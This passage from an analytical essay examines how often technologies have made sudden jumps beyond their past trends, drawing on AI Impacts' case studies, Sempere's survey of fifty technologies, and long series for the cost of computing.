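The other reason is that the argon flash had already made the trend steeper. AI Impacts compared the 1960 laser with the trend from the 1936 arc lamp to the 1943 flash. Two points seven years apart are a weak basis for a trend, and the laser might have counted as a jump against a longer one. Most of the laser's advantage came later anyway. The best lasers now produce light about ten million billion times as intense as an argon flash.

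Few people were trying to maximise light intensity when the laser or the argon flash appeared. Charles Townes, one of the laser's inventors, thought the necessary physics was available by about 1930. The argon flash could probably have been invented sooner too, if anyone had wanted a brighter flash enough to use explosives.

Researchers have also tried to slow light down by passing it through special materials. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in slow light technology* (2020) finds jumps of 22 years' progress in 1995 and 37 years' progress in 1999, but the earlier trend is too short and unclear for either figure to be very informative.

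### Penicillin and syphilis

Penicillin seems likely to have caused a jump in medicine, and syphilis was one of the main diseases it cured. About one in ten Americans had syphilis in the 1930s, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Syphilis 100 years later*. American factories began mass-producing penicillin between 1942 and 1944, and doctors soon preferred it to every other treatment for syphilis.

AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) nevertheless finds no jump equal to ten years of progress in American syphilis deaths or cases. The largest sudden drop in deaths, in about 1940, equalled five years of progress. Penicillin can't explain that drop, because as late as June 1942 the country had only enough American-made penicillin to treat ten people. A national campaign of public education, blood tests and clinics had begun in 1938 and may have helped, but AI Impacts finds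 the timing strange and suspects it may be missing something.

Reported cases fell by about 80% over fifteen years. The largest step, in 1944, equaled four years of progress. This is weaker evidence than the record of deaths because the figures start in 1941, which gives only three years of data for calculating the earlier trend.

Deaths and cases also depend on how quickly factories can make a drug and how many people take it, so they could fall gradually even if the drug was a sudden improvement. But penicillin wasn't clearly better at curing patients who completed their treatment. Doctors already combined arsenic-based drugs with bismuth, which cured more than 90% of patients who finished the course, according to a 1962 review that AI Impacts quotes. With penicillin, about 85% had clear blood tests after 11 months, and this fell to 60% for patients treated after May 1944. These figures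 are only roughly comparable because the two measures of success may not be the same.

The big difference was how many patients finished treatment. The older treatment took about a year of injections and could be dangerous, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough to cure them. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly everyone could complete it. If we treat the success rates as comparable, the older treatment cured about 23 of every 100 patients who started it, while penicillin cured between 60 and 85, roughly three to four times as many.

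Grace (2015), in *Penicillin and syphilis*, suggested that a fourfold gain of this kind could be worth thirty years of progress or much more, if little had improved since the first arsenic drug, Salvarsan, in 1910. But AI Impacts' usual method would subtract the roughly thirty years since Salvarsan, so penicillin would count as a jump only if it were worth more than forty years of progress. Grace was also puzzled that so many patients would abandon treatment for a disease that could kill them, and took this as a sign that she had misunderstood something.

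The measure most likely to have jumped is the total burden of treatment, including its cost, length, pain and danger. Nobody has a good data series for this. Building one would require records of side effects and dropouts for many earlier treatments, and some way to weigh a month of injections against a small risk of death.

Before Salvarsan, doctors commonly treated syphilis with mercury, which could take years, poisoned many patients and may not have worked. Salvarsan was also dangerous, but it was such an improvement that people called it the "magic bullet". AI Impacts tentatively guesses that penicillin was huge progress but not a large jump, because treatment had already been improving so quickly.

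### Artificial fertiliser and HIV drugs

The Haber process, which turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia for fertiliser, gives a rough test of the same pattern in materials. Korzekwa says that two other processes preceded it, in 1910 and 1912, and that the second was more than twice as good as the first. The first factory to use the Haber process opened in 1913. If performance was doubling every two years, a process introduced that year would have to be about 45 times as good as its predecessor to count as a ten-year jump. Korzekwa dates the Haber process to 1920, which would raise the requirement to about 500 times. We can't calculate the actual jump because the comparison doesn't include the Haber process's own performance on the same measure. Grace looked into the process in 2015 and didn't think it involved much of a jump.

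The drug combinations that doctors began using against HIV in the 1990s may have had a more abrupt effect than penicillin. *HAART and STDs*, a study of these drugs in the United States, finds that HIV death rates fell immediately in the states that had the most AIDS cases beforehand and took up the treatment most. The fall was larger among men, who were also more likely to have AIDS and take the drugs. But comparing states doesn't show how many years early the improvement came. To work that out, we would need the death rate in each year before and after the drugs arrived, and a clear earlier trend in how well doctors could treat the disease.

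## How often jumps occur in two surveys of technologies

AI Impacts examined 38 trends from 21 areas of technology and found 88 jumps worth at least ten years of earlier progress. Thirty-nine of the jumps were large (a century or more), 20 were robust, and 14 were both. All 88 came from 20 of the trends, and 12 of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. Nuño Sempere's survey covered 50 technologies, which he chose more fairly but studied less closely. It suggests a lower share, about 8% to 10%.

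### The ten largest clear breaks

AI Impacts' *cases of discontinuous technological progress* lists the ten events behind the 14 large, robust jumps. There are fewer events than jumps because one event can break several records.

| Event | Year | What jumped | Years of earlier progress | Trends in which it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | about 9,000 | 3 |
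| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 | 2 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 | 1 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 | 1 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of any object | 227 | 1 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of people and of weapons across the Atlantic | 351 | 2 |
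| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Bridge span | 132 | 1 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per kilogram of explosive | about 7,000 | 1 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 | 1 |
| YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Temperature of superconductors | 140 | 1 |

The Pyramid of Djoser counts three times because three of the height records that AI Impacts tracked were still identical when it was built. Grace finds the number of events more interesting than the number of jumps, since people can define any number of similar trends.

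Another 53 events caused smaller or less certain jumps. Five caused robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. The other 48 departed from trends so noisy, short or sparse that Grace didn't find the departures remarkable. The figures for book production, for example, come only every 50 or 100 years. Two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each seem to be over a thousand years ahead of the trend, but AI Impacts may be missing records of the gins that came before them.

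### Why the rates differ

AI Impacts gives several rates for large, robust jumps, from 0.02% to 32%, and each answers a different question.

| Rate | Share of what | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | Trends | How likely is a trend in the collection to contain a jump somewhere in the period studied? |
| 0.1% a year | Years, averaged trend by trend | In a typical trend, how likely is a jump in any one year? |
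| 0.02% a year | All years of all trends together | How likely is a jump in a year picked from the whole collection? |
| 1.4% | New data points | When a new value enters the record, how likely is it to be a jump? |
| 14% | Total progress | How much of the improvement came from jumps? |

The two yearly rates differ because some trends are much longer than others. Suppose one trend lasted 100 years and had one jump, while another lasted 9,900 years and had none. The short trend's rate is 1% a year and the long one's is zero, so the average is 0.5%. But if we pool the years, there is one jump in 10,000 years, or 0.01% a year.

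Fourteen jumps at a rate of 0.02% a year imply about 70,000 years of records across all the trends. The three structure trends that include Djoser cover nearly 12,000 years each, so they probably account for about half of these. The pooled rate therefore mostly describes ancient and medieval times, and AI Impacts warns that it depends heavily on how many early centuries with poor data it includes.

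For modern technology, even 0.1% a year may be too low. Nine of the ten events happened between 1858 and 1987. The 38 trends had 11 large, robust jumps between 1800 and 2020, and they can't have covered more than 8,360 years in that period (38 times 220), so the average rate was at least 0.13% a year. At that rate, a trend has about a 12% chance of a jump in a century, compared with 2% at the pooled rate.

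Large jumps make up a larger share of progress than of data points, partly because each jump is a single data point but usually contains much more progress than an ordinary one. Among trends with at least one large, robust jump, such jumps made up 4.9% of new data points and 38% of all progress.

The 14% figure is the most useful one for predicting whether a technology will reach a particular level through a jump. If we pick a level at random from the range a trend has covered, there is on average a 14% chance that the trend passed it in a large, robust jump. The George Washington Bridge, for instance, nearly doubled the record length, so bridges passed every length in between in a single step. We can't use the figure to predict when a trend will reach a given level.

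### How AI Impacts chose its trends

All these rates are only a loose upper bound, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain a jump. AI Impacts says they followed no formal procedure for choosing among the roughly ninety suggestions they collected.

The selection may have been less effective than this suggests. Grace reports that many of the suggested jumps turned out not to be jumps, while the team found others where it wasn't looking for them. One suggestion could also lead the team to examine several trends. AI Impacts gives the example of a tip that fishing hooks became much stronger in 1997. The researchers might then look for data on the hooks' cost and the number of fish one hook could catch, as well as their strength.

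Other parts of the method also cause it to miss jumps. The researchers studied many trends for limited periods, and they excluded points when they suspected that earlier data were missing. For seven trends, they had so little data that they could usually check only whether a single development was plausibly a jump, and they found no jumps in any of the seven.

Sempere thinks that requiring jumps to be robust excludes some real ones. His example is the price of books, which seems to have dropped sharply after the printing press. Grace doesn't count it because prices had fallen by a similar amount not long before, supposedly when paper replaced parchment, and because the data are very uncertain. Her decision is reasonable for a list of clear cases, but such a list will leave out some real jumps.

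The "upper bound" therefore rests on a judgment that the search for abrupt cases inflated the rate more than missing data lowered it. This is probably true of the 32% figure, since few people would suggest a technology because it had improved smoothly. But nobody has measured either effect.

### Sempere's fifty technologies

Sempere's Wikipedia list avoids this kind of selection. After reading about each of the 50 technologies, mostly on Wikipedia, he concluded that 19 had probably jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't.

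Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, gives a verdict and a short reason for each technology. He classed 12 of the jumps as "big". They are in aviation, nuclear technology, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, cars, transistors and the polymerase chain reaction (a method of copying DNA). Eleven of the 12 are among his 19 probable cases, and the transistor is among his 13 uncertain ones.

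His reasons vary a lot. For rockets, he cites a new nozzle that raised efficiency from 2% to 64%, which sounds like a jump in the AI Impacts sense. For petroleum, he cites the industry's rapid growth from about 1850, which could mean only that people used much more petroleum. For radar, he cites the speed of wartime development, but fast development can also consist of many small steps. In three of the big cases (nuclear technology, spaceflight and the polymerase chain reaction), the jump came at the beginning of the technology, when there may be no earlier trend to measure it against.

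The list also includes some technologies that could hardly have jumped, such as perpetual motion machines, none of which work, and nanotechnology, which Sempere thought hadn't really started. Removing these to count only working technologies would slightly raise the rate of jumps.

### From 24% to a yearly rate

Twelve big jumps in 50 technologies is a rate of 24%. Sempere assumed that a more thorough investigation would find that only a third of these jumps were large and robust, because about a third of the trends AI Impacts examined had such a jump. That leaves four technologies in 50, or 8%, which he rounded to about 10%.

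Sempere then estimated how long a technology takes to make its first big jump. The average is 1,055 years from the first mention of the technology, which implies about a 0.1% chance a year. But several of these technologies date back thousands of years, and only printing had a big jump before 1850. He therefore left out printing and counted from 1750, or from when the technology began if that was later. The other 11 technologies took between 13 and 163 years, with an average of 88. This implies roughly a 1% chance a year for a technology that has a big jump at some point.

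Multiplying 10% by 1% gives Sempere's overall estimate of 0.1% a year. This matches one of the AI Impacts rates, perhaps by coincidence. The 1% rate covers only the years before a technology's first jump, so it leaves out the quiet years afterwards. Going by the starting dates in Sempere's database, the 50 technologies had a combined history of about 11,000 years between 1750 and 2020. Eleven first big jumps in that time works out to 0.1% a year. If only a third of these were large and robust, the rate falls to about 0.03%.

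This lower rate is the better estimate for a random technology in a random year since 1750. Sempere's 1% a year is better if we know that a technology will have a big jump but hasn't had it yet, which people rarely know in practice.

### The reply from AI Impacts

A researcher at AI Impacts replied that the two surveys cover successive stages of the same process. Sempere had estimated what share of all technologies are promising candidates for a jump, and AI Impacts had measured what share of such candidates had large, robust jumps. This supports Sempere's decision to multiply the two shares.

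The researcher then checked the eight technologies that both surveys had covered. Sempere had classed seven as big jumps and one as a possible medium jump. AI Impacts had found jumps in three of the eight, all large and robust. Without the possible medium jump, the share is three of seven, or about 43%, somewhat more than the third Sempere had assumed. If the same share of his 12 big jumps were large and robust, there would be about five in 50 technologies, or 10%.

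Sempere answered that eight cases are too few to rule out a share of one third. If the true share were 32%, the chance of exactly three jumps in eight cases would be 27%, and the chance of exactly two would be 28%.

The researcher's more basic objection was that Sempere's list mixes broad categories, such as robotics, with narrow ones, such as condoms. A broad category contains many technologies, so it could easily include at least one jump even if jumps are very rare. In that case, the rate for a single technology would be much lower than 10%. This matters for AI, which the researcher thought might be more like a broad category.

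Sempere pointed out that a technology's breadth could make jumps more or less likely. A broad field may attract more money and talent, but an advance in one small part of it improves the whole field less. He divided his list into 21 broad and 29 narrow technologies.

| Size of the jump | Broad technologies | Narrow technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Big | 24% | 24% |
| Medium | 29% | 10% |
| Small | 14% | 28% |
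| None | 33% | 38% |

Big jumps were equally common in both groups, while medium ones were more common in broad technologies. This is only weak evidence against the objection. Sempere decided which technologies were broad after judging their jumps, and with groups this small, the comparison could easily miss a real difference of 20 percentage points. His narrow technologies can also be measured in many ways. Rockets, for instance, have records for speed, altitude, accuracy and efficiency, so the comparison doesn't show how often a single metric jumps.

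### How much the results depend on the method

The AI Impacts share is fairly stable if we keep the same cases and count them differently.

| Way of counting | Cases with a large, robust jump | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All trends | 12 of 38 | 32% |
| Without the seven trends with very little data | 12 of 31 | 39% |
| Without the Pyramid of Djoser | 9 of 38 | 24% |
| Areas of technology instead of trends | 9 of 21 | 43% |
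| Areas, with the three for crossing the Atlantic combined | 7 of 19 | 37% |

Removing the Pyramid of Djoser matters because it is the only one of the ten events from before 1858, and the evidence that it was a jump relies on a few uncertain heights. Counting areas instead of trends usually avoids counting the same event several times. Combining the areas for crossing the Atlantic also avoids counting Alcock and Brown's flight twice, as a record for both passengers and weapons.

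Counting only the jumps that Grace judged robust reduces the number of large jumps from 39 to 14, but the number of trends with a large jump falls only from 15 to 12. Someone with different standards could therefore count a very different number of large jumps and still find that roughly a third of the trends had one.

Sempere's results depend more on his own judgment because he didn't calculate the size of each jump. He suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many, and suggested averaging several people's judgments. He noted that he was unfamiliar with chromatography, bladed weapons and automation, and particularly unsure about oscilloscopes.

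He also chose his metrics after reading each history. He looked at cost for aluminium, production speed for cars and efficiency for diesel engines. Choosing metrics this way makes it easier to find a jump. If any one metric had an 8% chance of having jumped, a technology with three independent metrics would have a 22% chance of a jump in at least one of them. AI Impacts has a similar problem, since it often chose a metric because someone had already said a particular invention transformed it.

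Both samples are also small. If we treat the cases as independent random draws, the 95% margin of error runs from 19% to 47% for the AI Impacts share, from 14% to 37% for Sempere's big jumps, and from 16% to 75% for the three confirmed cases out of seven. If that last range applies to Sempere's 12 big jumps, between 4% and 18% of his technologies had a large, robust jump. The true uncertainty is greater, because neither sample was random and some of the cases are related.

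About one in ten is therefore a reasonable rough estimate for a technology as broad as those on Sempere's list, but not for a single metric, which could jump much less often.

### What a better sample would need

A better survey would choose technologies at random from a list compiled for another purpose. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) uses patent data to divide technology into domains, and these could serve as the list. They would be more systematic than Wikipedia's list, but patents cover ancient technologies and secret weapons poorly.

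The researchers would need to choose their metrics before looking at each technology's history. For example, they might always use the main measure of performance and the cost of achieving it. They would also decide in advance which years to study, how much data they need and how to extend a trend. Several people could then judge each possible jump from an unlabelled graph, so that an invention's fame wouldn't influence them.

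Technologies with too little data would have to stay in the results as unknowns, because replacing them with technologies that are easier to measure would make the sample no longer random. There could be many unknowns, since AI Impacts says that good data are rarely available. This scarcity is one reason it didn't try to measure how often jumps occur in a well-defined group of metrics.

It would take less work to make quick judgments about the whole list, as Sempere did, and then measure a random sample of it in detail. The AI Impacts researcher who replied to him suggested something similar, which was that different people could do surveys like his to see whether their results agree, and someone could check a few of the cases more thoroughly.

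The sample would have to be much larger than the existing ones. If the true share is about 10%, estimating it to within five percentage points takes around 140 technologies. If the yearly rate is 0.1%, researchers would need about 10,000 years of data to expect ten jumps, for example 100 trends of a century each. Recording every step, not only the large ones, might reduce the data they need. Grace suggests that if the sizes of steps follow a recognisable distribution, the small ones could help to estimate the chance of a rare, large one.

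Nobody appears to have repeated either survey with a sample like this. M'Hamdi and Jeong's study of electronic components is perhaps the closest, because it used stated rules to choose most of its performance measures. Each measure needed at least 1,000 products in its category, 320 recorded values and a total change of about 41%. The researchers then reviewed what the measures meant and kept 204 of 907 candidates. They found 270 advances of more than 26% in 2,449 yearly observations, or about one for every nine observations.

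These advances are much smaller than most of the jumps in the older surveys. If a component had been improving by 5% a year, a 26% gain in one year would put it less than four years ahead of its trend. If it had been improving by 2% a year, the same gain would put it just over ten years ahead. M'Hamdi and Jeong don't report their results in years of earlier progress, so we can't tell how many of the 270 advances would count as jumps. Requiring a total change of 41% also excluded measures that had barely improved, which makes advances look more common. They add that gaps in the data can make several years of gains look like a single year's gain, and that they haven't yet compared their results with a model of smooth progress.

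*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) is a much larger study with nearly complete data. It covers 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks in nine fields, including superconductors, AI, programming contests and Formula 1 racing. The data include failed attempts as well as records, so they show how much work went into the periods when nothing improved. But the study doesn't provide a rate of large jumps, because it measures time in attempts instead of years and counts records of any size.

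They do give a reason to distrust averages from small samples. If every attempt were a random draw from the same pool, the hundredth would have a 1% chance of being the best so far, and 1,000 attempts would produce seven or eight records on average. Yin and Wang found that records accumulate faster than this and come in bursts. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the wait for the next one tended to be. As a result, tasks in the same field had very different numbers of records. If large jumps cluster similarly, a survey would need even more than 10,000 years of data to estimate their rate well, and those years should come from many separate trends.

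## Which trends jump, and how growth changes afterwards

The jumps AI Impacts found are spread unevenly across its 38 trends: 16 averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. If forecasters could recognise the jump-prone trends beforehand, they could predict jumps better than by applying one average rate to every technology.

### Types of metric

AI Impacts sorted its metrics in two ways. One was by what they describe. Technical metrics describe basic physical quantities, such as the energy of particles in an accelerator. Product metrics describe things people use, such as ships. Industry metrics cover a whole industry, such as all book production, and societal metrics cover society at large, such as deaths from syphilis.

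The other depends on how closely the metric matches the purpose of the activity. A feature is good to have but isn't the main aim, like the size of a ship. A performance proxy roughly measures the aim, like the amount of cotton one person can clean in a day. A value proxy also accounts for costs, like the real price of books.

| Type of metric | Trends | Trends with a jump | Jumps per trend | Large jumps per trend |
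|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 13 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical features | 8 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Product performance proxies | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All other types | 8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Trends in the size of objects, which are all product features, had over five jumps each. This is partly because some jumps were counted more than once, as a single tower can appear in several trends for the height of structures. Four of these height trends and two trends for Royal Navy ships account for at least 42 of the 73 jumps in product features. Without those six trends, product features still averaged about three jumps each.

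The contrast is smaller for large, robust jumps. The AI Impacts totals imply that ten of the 16 product features had at least one such jump, compared with two of the eight technical features (explosives and superconductors) and none of the other 14 trends.

Whether a trend jumps also seems to be related to its shape. Grace reports that all ten trends that looked linear at some times and exponential at others had jumps, compared with only about half of the 20 trends with a consistent shape. This is partly circular, because a jump can itself change which curve fits best. To use the pattern, a forecaster would have to classify the trend's shape before the jump.

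The researchers made all these comparisons after seeing the data, which weakens them as evidence. Anyone who sorts 38 trends in enough ways will find some groups with more jumps than others. Grace's list of patterns includes the involvement of Isambard Kingdom Brunel, who designed the *Great Eastern*. The other patterns came from the same search as this one, which nobody would use to make a forecast.

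How the trends were chosen could also produce a false pattern. Most are in the collection because somebody suspected a jump, and people may be better at spotting jumps in ships and towers than in laboratory measurements. Product features are also easier to measure. None of the three value proxies jumped, but their data were so poor that the researchers could easily have missed a jump.

The eight trends closest to basic physics weren't especially jumpy, which counts against Grace's expectation that metrics that depend on many parts would be smoother. Her reasoning was that the energy in a fuel might jump, but an engine's power depends on more than its fuel, and a car's speed depends on more than its engine. She also expected narrow records to be jumpier than broad ones, so that the top speed of Volkswagens would rise less evenly than the top speed of all cars. But a broad record can change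 slope abruptly even when everything within it is smooth. If the altitude record for rockets rises steadily, but faster than the one for aircraft, the overall record will suddenly steepen when rockets overtake aircraft.

### Jumps and faster growth

Grace counted a sharp change in growth rate in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. So at least 14 of the 20 trends with jumps had a sharp change in growth rate, compared with at most one of the 18 trends without jumps.

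Grace concludes that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely, but she calls this a quick observation that needs checking before anyone relies on it. The count also doesn't show how likely a particular jump is to start a faster trend, because those 20 trends had 88 jumps between them.

The table shows four of the changes. The published rates for superconductors and airspeed start from the record just before the jump, so they include the jump. The last column gives a rough rate without it.

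| Trend | Growth before | Growth after | After, without the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting temperature | 0.41 K a year | 5.7 K a year from 1986 | about 3.9 K a year |
| Airspeed | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year, 1955 to 1965 | about 100 mph a year |
| Land speed | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year, 1964 to 1965 | too short to separate |
| Light intensity | about 0.5% a year | about 90% a year, 1943 to 2008 | about 75% a year |

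Even with the jump removed, the growth rate rose a lot in every case where the calculation is possible. But the faster growth lasted longer in some cases than in others. The land speed figure covers only 1964 and 1965, when jet cars were taking over the record. The superconductor figure appears to run up to the 203 K that physicists reached under high pressure in 2015. At ordinary pressure, the record rose from 93 K in 1987 to 151 K in 2026, only about 1.5 K a year.

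AI Impacts gives growth of 190% a year in its study of light intensity, but the correct figure is probably 90%, which Grace gives. Growth of 190% a year for 65 years would multiply intensity by about 10³⁰, whereas the best lasers are only about 10¹⁶ times as intense as the argon flash of 1943. AI Impacts probably misreported a yearly factor of 1.9, which is growth of 90%, as growth of 190%.

A burst of growth can also fade once people have exploited a new method. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the light bulb as a similar example from the economy. It raised productivity growth while people were adopting it. Once the market was saturated, output per hour stayed higher but no longer grew faster than before. An observer partway through such a rise could easily mistake it for a permanent change in the growth rate.

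Growth can also speed up without a jump. Telecommunications performance never jumped ten years ahead of its past trend, but Korzekwa notes that it doubled every six years before fibre optics and every two years afterwards. He is unsure how to interpret this, because a single curve of ever-faster growth also fits the whole history of more than 150 years.

### How sparse records turn a change of pace into a jump

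Some of the link between jumps and growth rates may come from how jumps are measured. Suppose a machine's output rises by one unit a year until 1900 and by ten after that, with no sudden step. If records survive only for every twentieth year, the usual calculation gives two jumps.

| Year | Record | Earlier rate | Jump by the usual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 60 | none | none |
| 1880 | 80 | none | none |
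| 1900 | 100 | 1 a year | none |
| 1920 | 300 | 1 a year | 200 − 20 = 180 years |
| 1940 | 500 | 4 a year | 50 − 20 = 30 years |

The second jump appears because, after only one surprise, AI Impacts would still compare the 1940 record with the average rate since 1860. The 1920 record has raised that average to four units a year. Both jumps disappear if there are records for every year. The 1901 record would then be 110, a gain of ten units in one year, which is only nine years ahead of the old trend.

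When there are no records in between, later ones can help. A line through the 1920 and 1940 records, extended backwards, reaches 100 in 1900, which is where the old trend was, so a change of pace fully explains the records. If the machine had made a single leap and returned to its old pace, the record would have been 300 in 1920 and 320 in 1940. Extending that line back to 1900 gives 280, far above the actual 100, so there would have to have been a leap or a short burst of even faster growth. But the 1920 record is the same in both cases, so nobody could have told them apart that year.

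The superconductors of 1987 pass this test. Extrapolating back one year from 93 K at 3.9 K a year gives 89 K, but the actual record in 1986 was 35 K. The Fairey Delta 2's 1956 airspeed record also passes, since it came within a year of the previous record and beat it by about 300 miles an hour. The test is less useful for book production, because the figures are so far apart in time that a change in growth rate could easily look like a jump.

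### Korzekwa's four patterns

In 2022, Korzekwa described four patterns he had noticed while studying these cases. They concern advances that brought important new abilities, such as flight, the telegraph and the transistor. He left out most record-breaking ships and buildings, because people often built those by scaling up existing methods.

He thinks the first version of a new technology is almost always poor. The first equipment for purifying penicillin, for instance, didn't make enough to save the first patient. He thinks this is because inventors who want to reach a milestone concentrate on the one or two qualities it requires and sacrifice the rest. A team converting a bomber to cross the Atlantic mainly needs range, so it can give up the ability to carry bombs. Nuclear weapons are his clearest counterexample.

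Progress tends to speed up after a jump. Sailing ships took about 300 years to double their speed across the Atlantic. Steamships doubled theirs in about 50 years, and aircraft doubled theirs twice in less than 40. A crude first version leaves many easy improvements to make, and people learn more quickly once they have a working device. Computer hardware is a counterexample, since its progress stayed smooth through major changes in the underlying technology.

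Korzekwa also found that lesser-known advances often came shortly before the famous one. These earlier advances sometimes shrank or removed a jump that he had expected to find, as the argon flash did for the laser. Even nuclear weapons came a few years after a notable improvement in chemical explosives. One possible explanation, which he calls boring, is that technology in general was accelerating from about 1700 until 1950. Almost any invention from that period would then follow unusually fast progress.

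Korzekwa's last pattern is that experts disagree about what will work until someone succeeds. The team behind the first transatlantic telegraph cable disagreed about how signals travel along very long cables, which eventually led to the cable's failure. Doubts and misunderstandings about penicillin delayed its development by about ten years. Alexander Fleming, who discovered it, insisted that it was suitable only for surface infections. The teams competing to fly the Atlantic, though, don't seem to have disagreed about anything major. Korzekwa adds that the experts were usually uncertain rather than confused, since they agreed on the outline of the problem and mostly knew which questions were still open.

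He thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that at least one of the four patterns is mostly wrong. He didn't test them statistically, and his cases were mostly candidate jumps with clear measures of progress. They were also all successes, which is a particular problem for forecasting. Experts also disagree about projects that never work, and most poor prototypes probably lead nowhere. To tell whether disagreement or a bad first version is a useful sign, we would need to know how often each comes before a failure.

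### Causes that a forecaster could have used

The main proposed causes of jumps are threshold effects, new physical principles, sudden investment, and attention to a previously neglected metric. Each fits some, but not all, of the ten largest clear breaks.

Threshold effects explain the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the first intercontinental missile well. They also fit the telegraph cables, because telegraphs were already fast on land. But crossing a threshold produces a jump only if the new method is by then far better than the old one. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship, so it produced no jump in speed.

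Most new science causes no jump, though new physical principles seem important for nuclear weapons, and the ceramic superconductors overturned what most physicists expected. Grace glanced at a list of scientific discoveries and counted about 70 of similar importance in the twentieth century, including penicillin. The laser produced light in an entirely new way without causing a jump. The argon flash did cause one, though AI Impacts says it used no fundamentally new physics.

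If even the worst working version of a new technology is far above the existing record, its first success will cause a jump. This helps explain the difference between nuclear weapons and lasers. Even a poor nuclear weapon is far more powerful for its weight than TNT, whereas a laser can be dim. Similarly, a ballistic missile must be very fast to cross an ocean at all, whereas a jet car can be slow. This reasoning doesn't explain the superconductors, since the first of the new ceramics worked at only 35 K.

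Sudden investment is harder to separate from the other causes, because the prospect of a jump can attract investment. Grace compares nuclear weapons to toothpaste sold only by the bucket. Someone might buy a bucket, but would probably buy less if small tubes were available. Governments could not get slightly better bombs from a little nuclear research, so they had reason to spend either a great deal or almost nothing. On this account, the physics explains both the jump and some of the spending. By contrast, the decision to build such a huge ship was a large part of the cause of the *Great Eastern*'s jump.

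Neglect might explain why features jump more than performance proxies. If few people are trying to improve something, the record may be far below what existing methods could achieve. The argon flash is an example. In the 1910s and 1920s, researchers in film and explosives wanted short, bright flashes, but they mostly worked on convenience, repeatability and total light. The Paris Gun may be another example, if armies could have built it earlier. But some jumps came in areas that were not neglected. Ocean liner companies had competed over speed for decades before the first transatlantic flight, and people had wanted stronger explosives for centuries.

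These causes also differ in how much they could have told a forecaster beforehand.

| Advance | What someone could have checked | What it would have suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed and range of planes on shorter flights | The first non-stop crossing would easily beat the liners |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released by fission, after its discovery in 1938 | A working bomb would be far stronger for its weight than any chemical one |
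| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed a missile needs to coast across an ocean | The jump would be worth hundreds of years |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | The 1924 design | The span would be about 3,500 feet |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest height possible with existing guns | A jump might be possible, with no sign of when |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | The accepted theory of superconductors | Wrongly, that 93 K was out of reach |

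The most useful way to predict a jump was to follow a technology that couldn't yet compete for the record and work out how well it would perform when it could. This predicts the size of a jump better than its date. Plans for a large project can help predict both, as long as the project isn't secret and the builders finish it. Knowing that people have neglected a metric helps much less, because they may go on neglecting it.

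Nobody has tested these methods on a fair sample of technologies, including ones that never jumped. Such a test would have to count false alarms. For example, a forecaster in 1960 who looked only at what jet engines could eventually do might have wrongly predicted a large jump in the land speed record.

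## Long cost and performance series in computing and other technologies

Researchers have tracked the cost or performance of dozens of technologies, usually without looking for jumps, so their data are a useful check on collections of suspected jumps. The data mostly show steady improvement, at rates that differ enormously between technologies. But many of the series cover only ten to forty years, which is too short to show how often very large jumps occur.

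### The cost of computing since 1850

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) compared 253 calculators and computers with arithmetic by hand. A million standard calculations would take 278 hours by hand and cost about $500 in 2006 prices. By 2006, a computer could do them for about six billionths of a cent.

Almost all of this improvement came after the early 1940s. The table converts Nordhaus's growth rates into ordinary percentages.

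| Period | Yearly fall in the cost of computing | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | 0.6% | over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 1.1 years |

Nordhaus calls the break in the 1940s a discontinuity, and puts the most likely date at 1944. His regression can't show whether it was a jump or a change in growth rate, because it only allows for changes in growth rate. The data for individual periods are more helpful. The typical device of the 1940s was 94 times as fast as that of 1900 to 1939. By the usual calculation, that speed was about 165 years ahead of the earlier trend, and the fall in cost was about 90 years ahead.

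However, these figures compare medians for whole periods, and sparse data can make a change in the rate of progress look like a jump. Nordhaus's growth rates imply a gap of about 24 years between the two groups of devices. At the following decade's rates, the entire gain in speed would have taken less than ten years, and the entire fall in cost just over three. Faster progress could therefore explain the whole change without a jump, especially in cost. The data before 1945 are also crude.

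Computing has progressed so fast since 1945 that a ten-year jump would have to be very large. At the average rate, a computer released a year after the last record would need to offer about 140 times as much computing per dollar as that record to qualify. Obvious jumps are missing partly because they are measured in years. The pace has also varied a lot, and Nordhaus couldn't explain why it slowed before the mid-1980s.

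To cover such a long period, Nordhaus had to link several measures of performance, from the speed of simple addition to results on modern test programs. He checked the resulting index by having a recent computer do simple sums. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person, close to the 410 billion the index implied.

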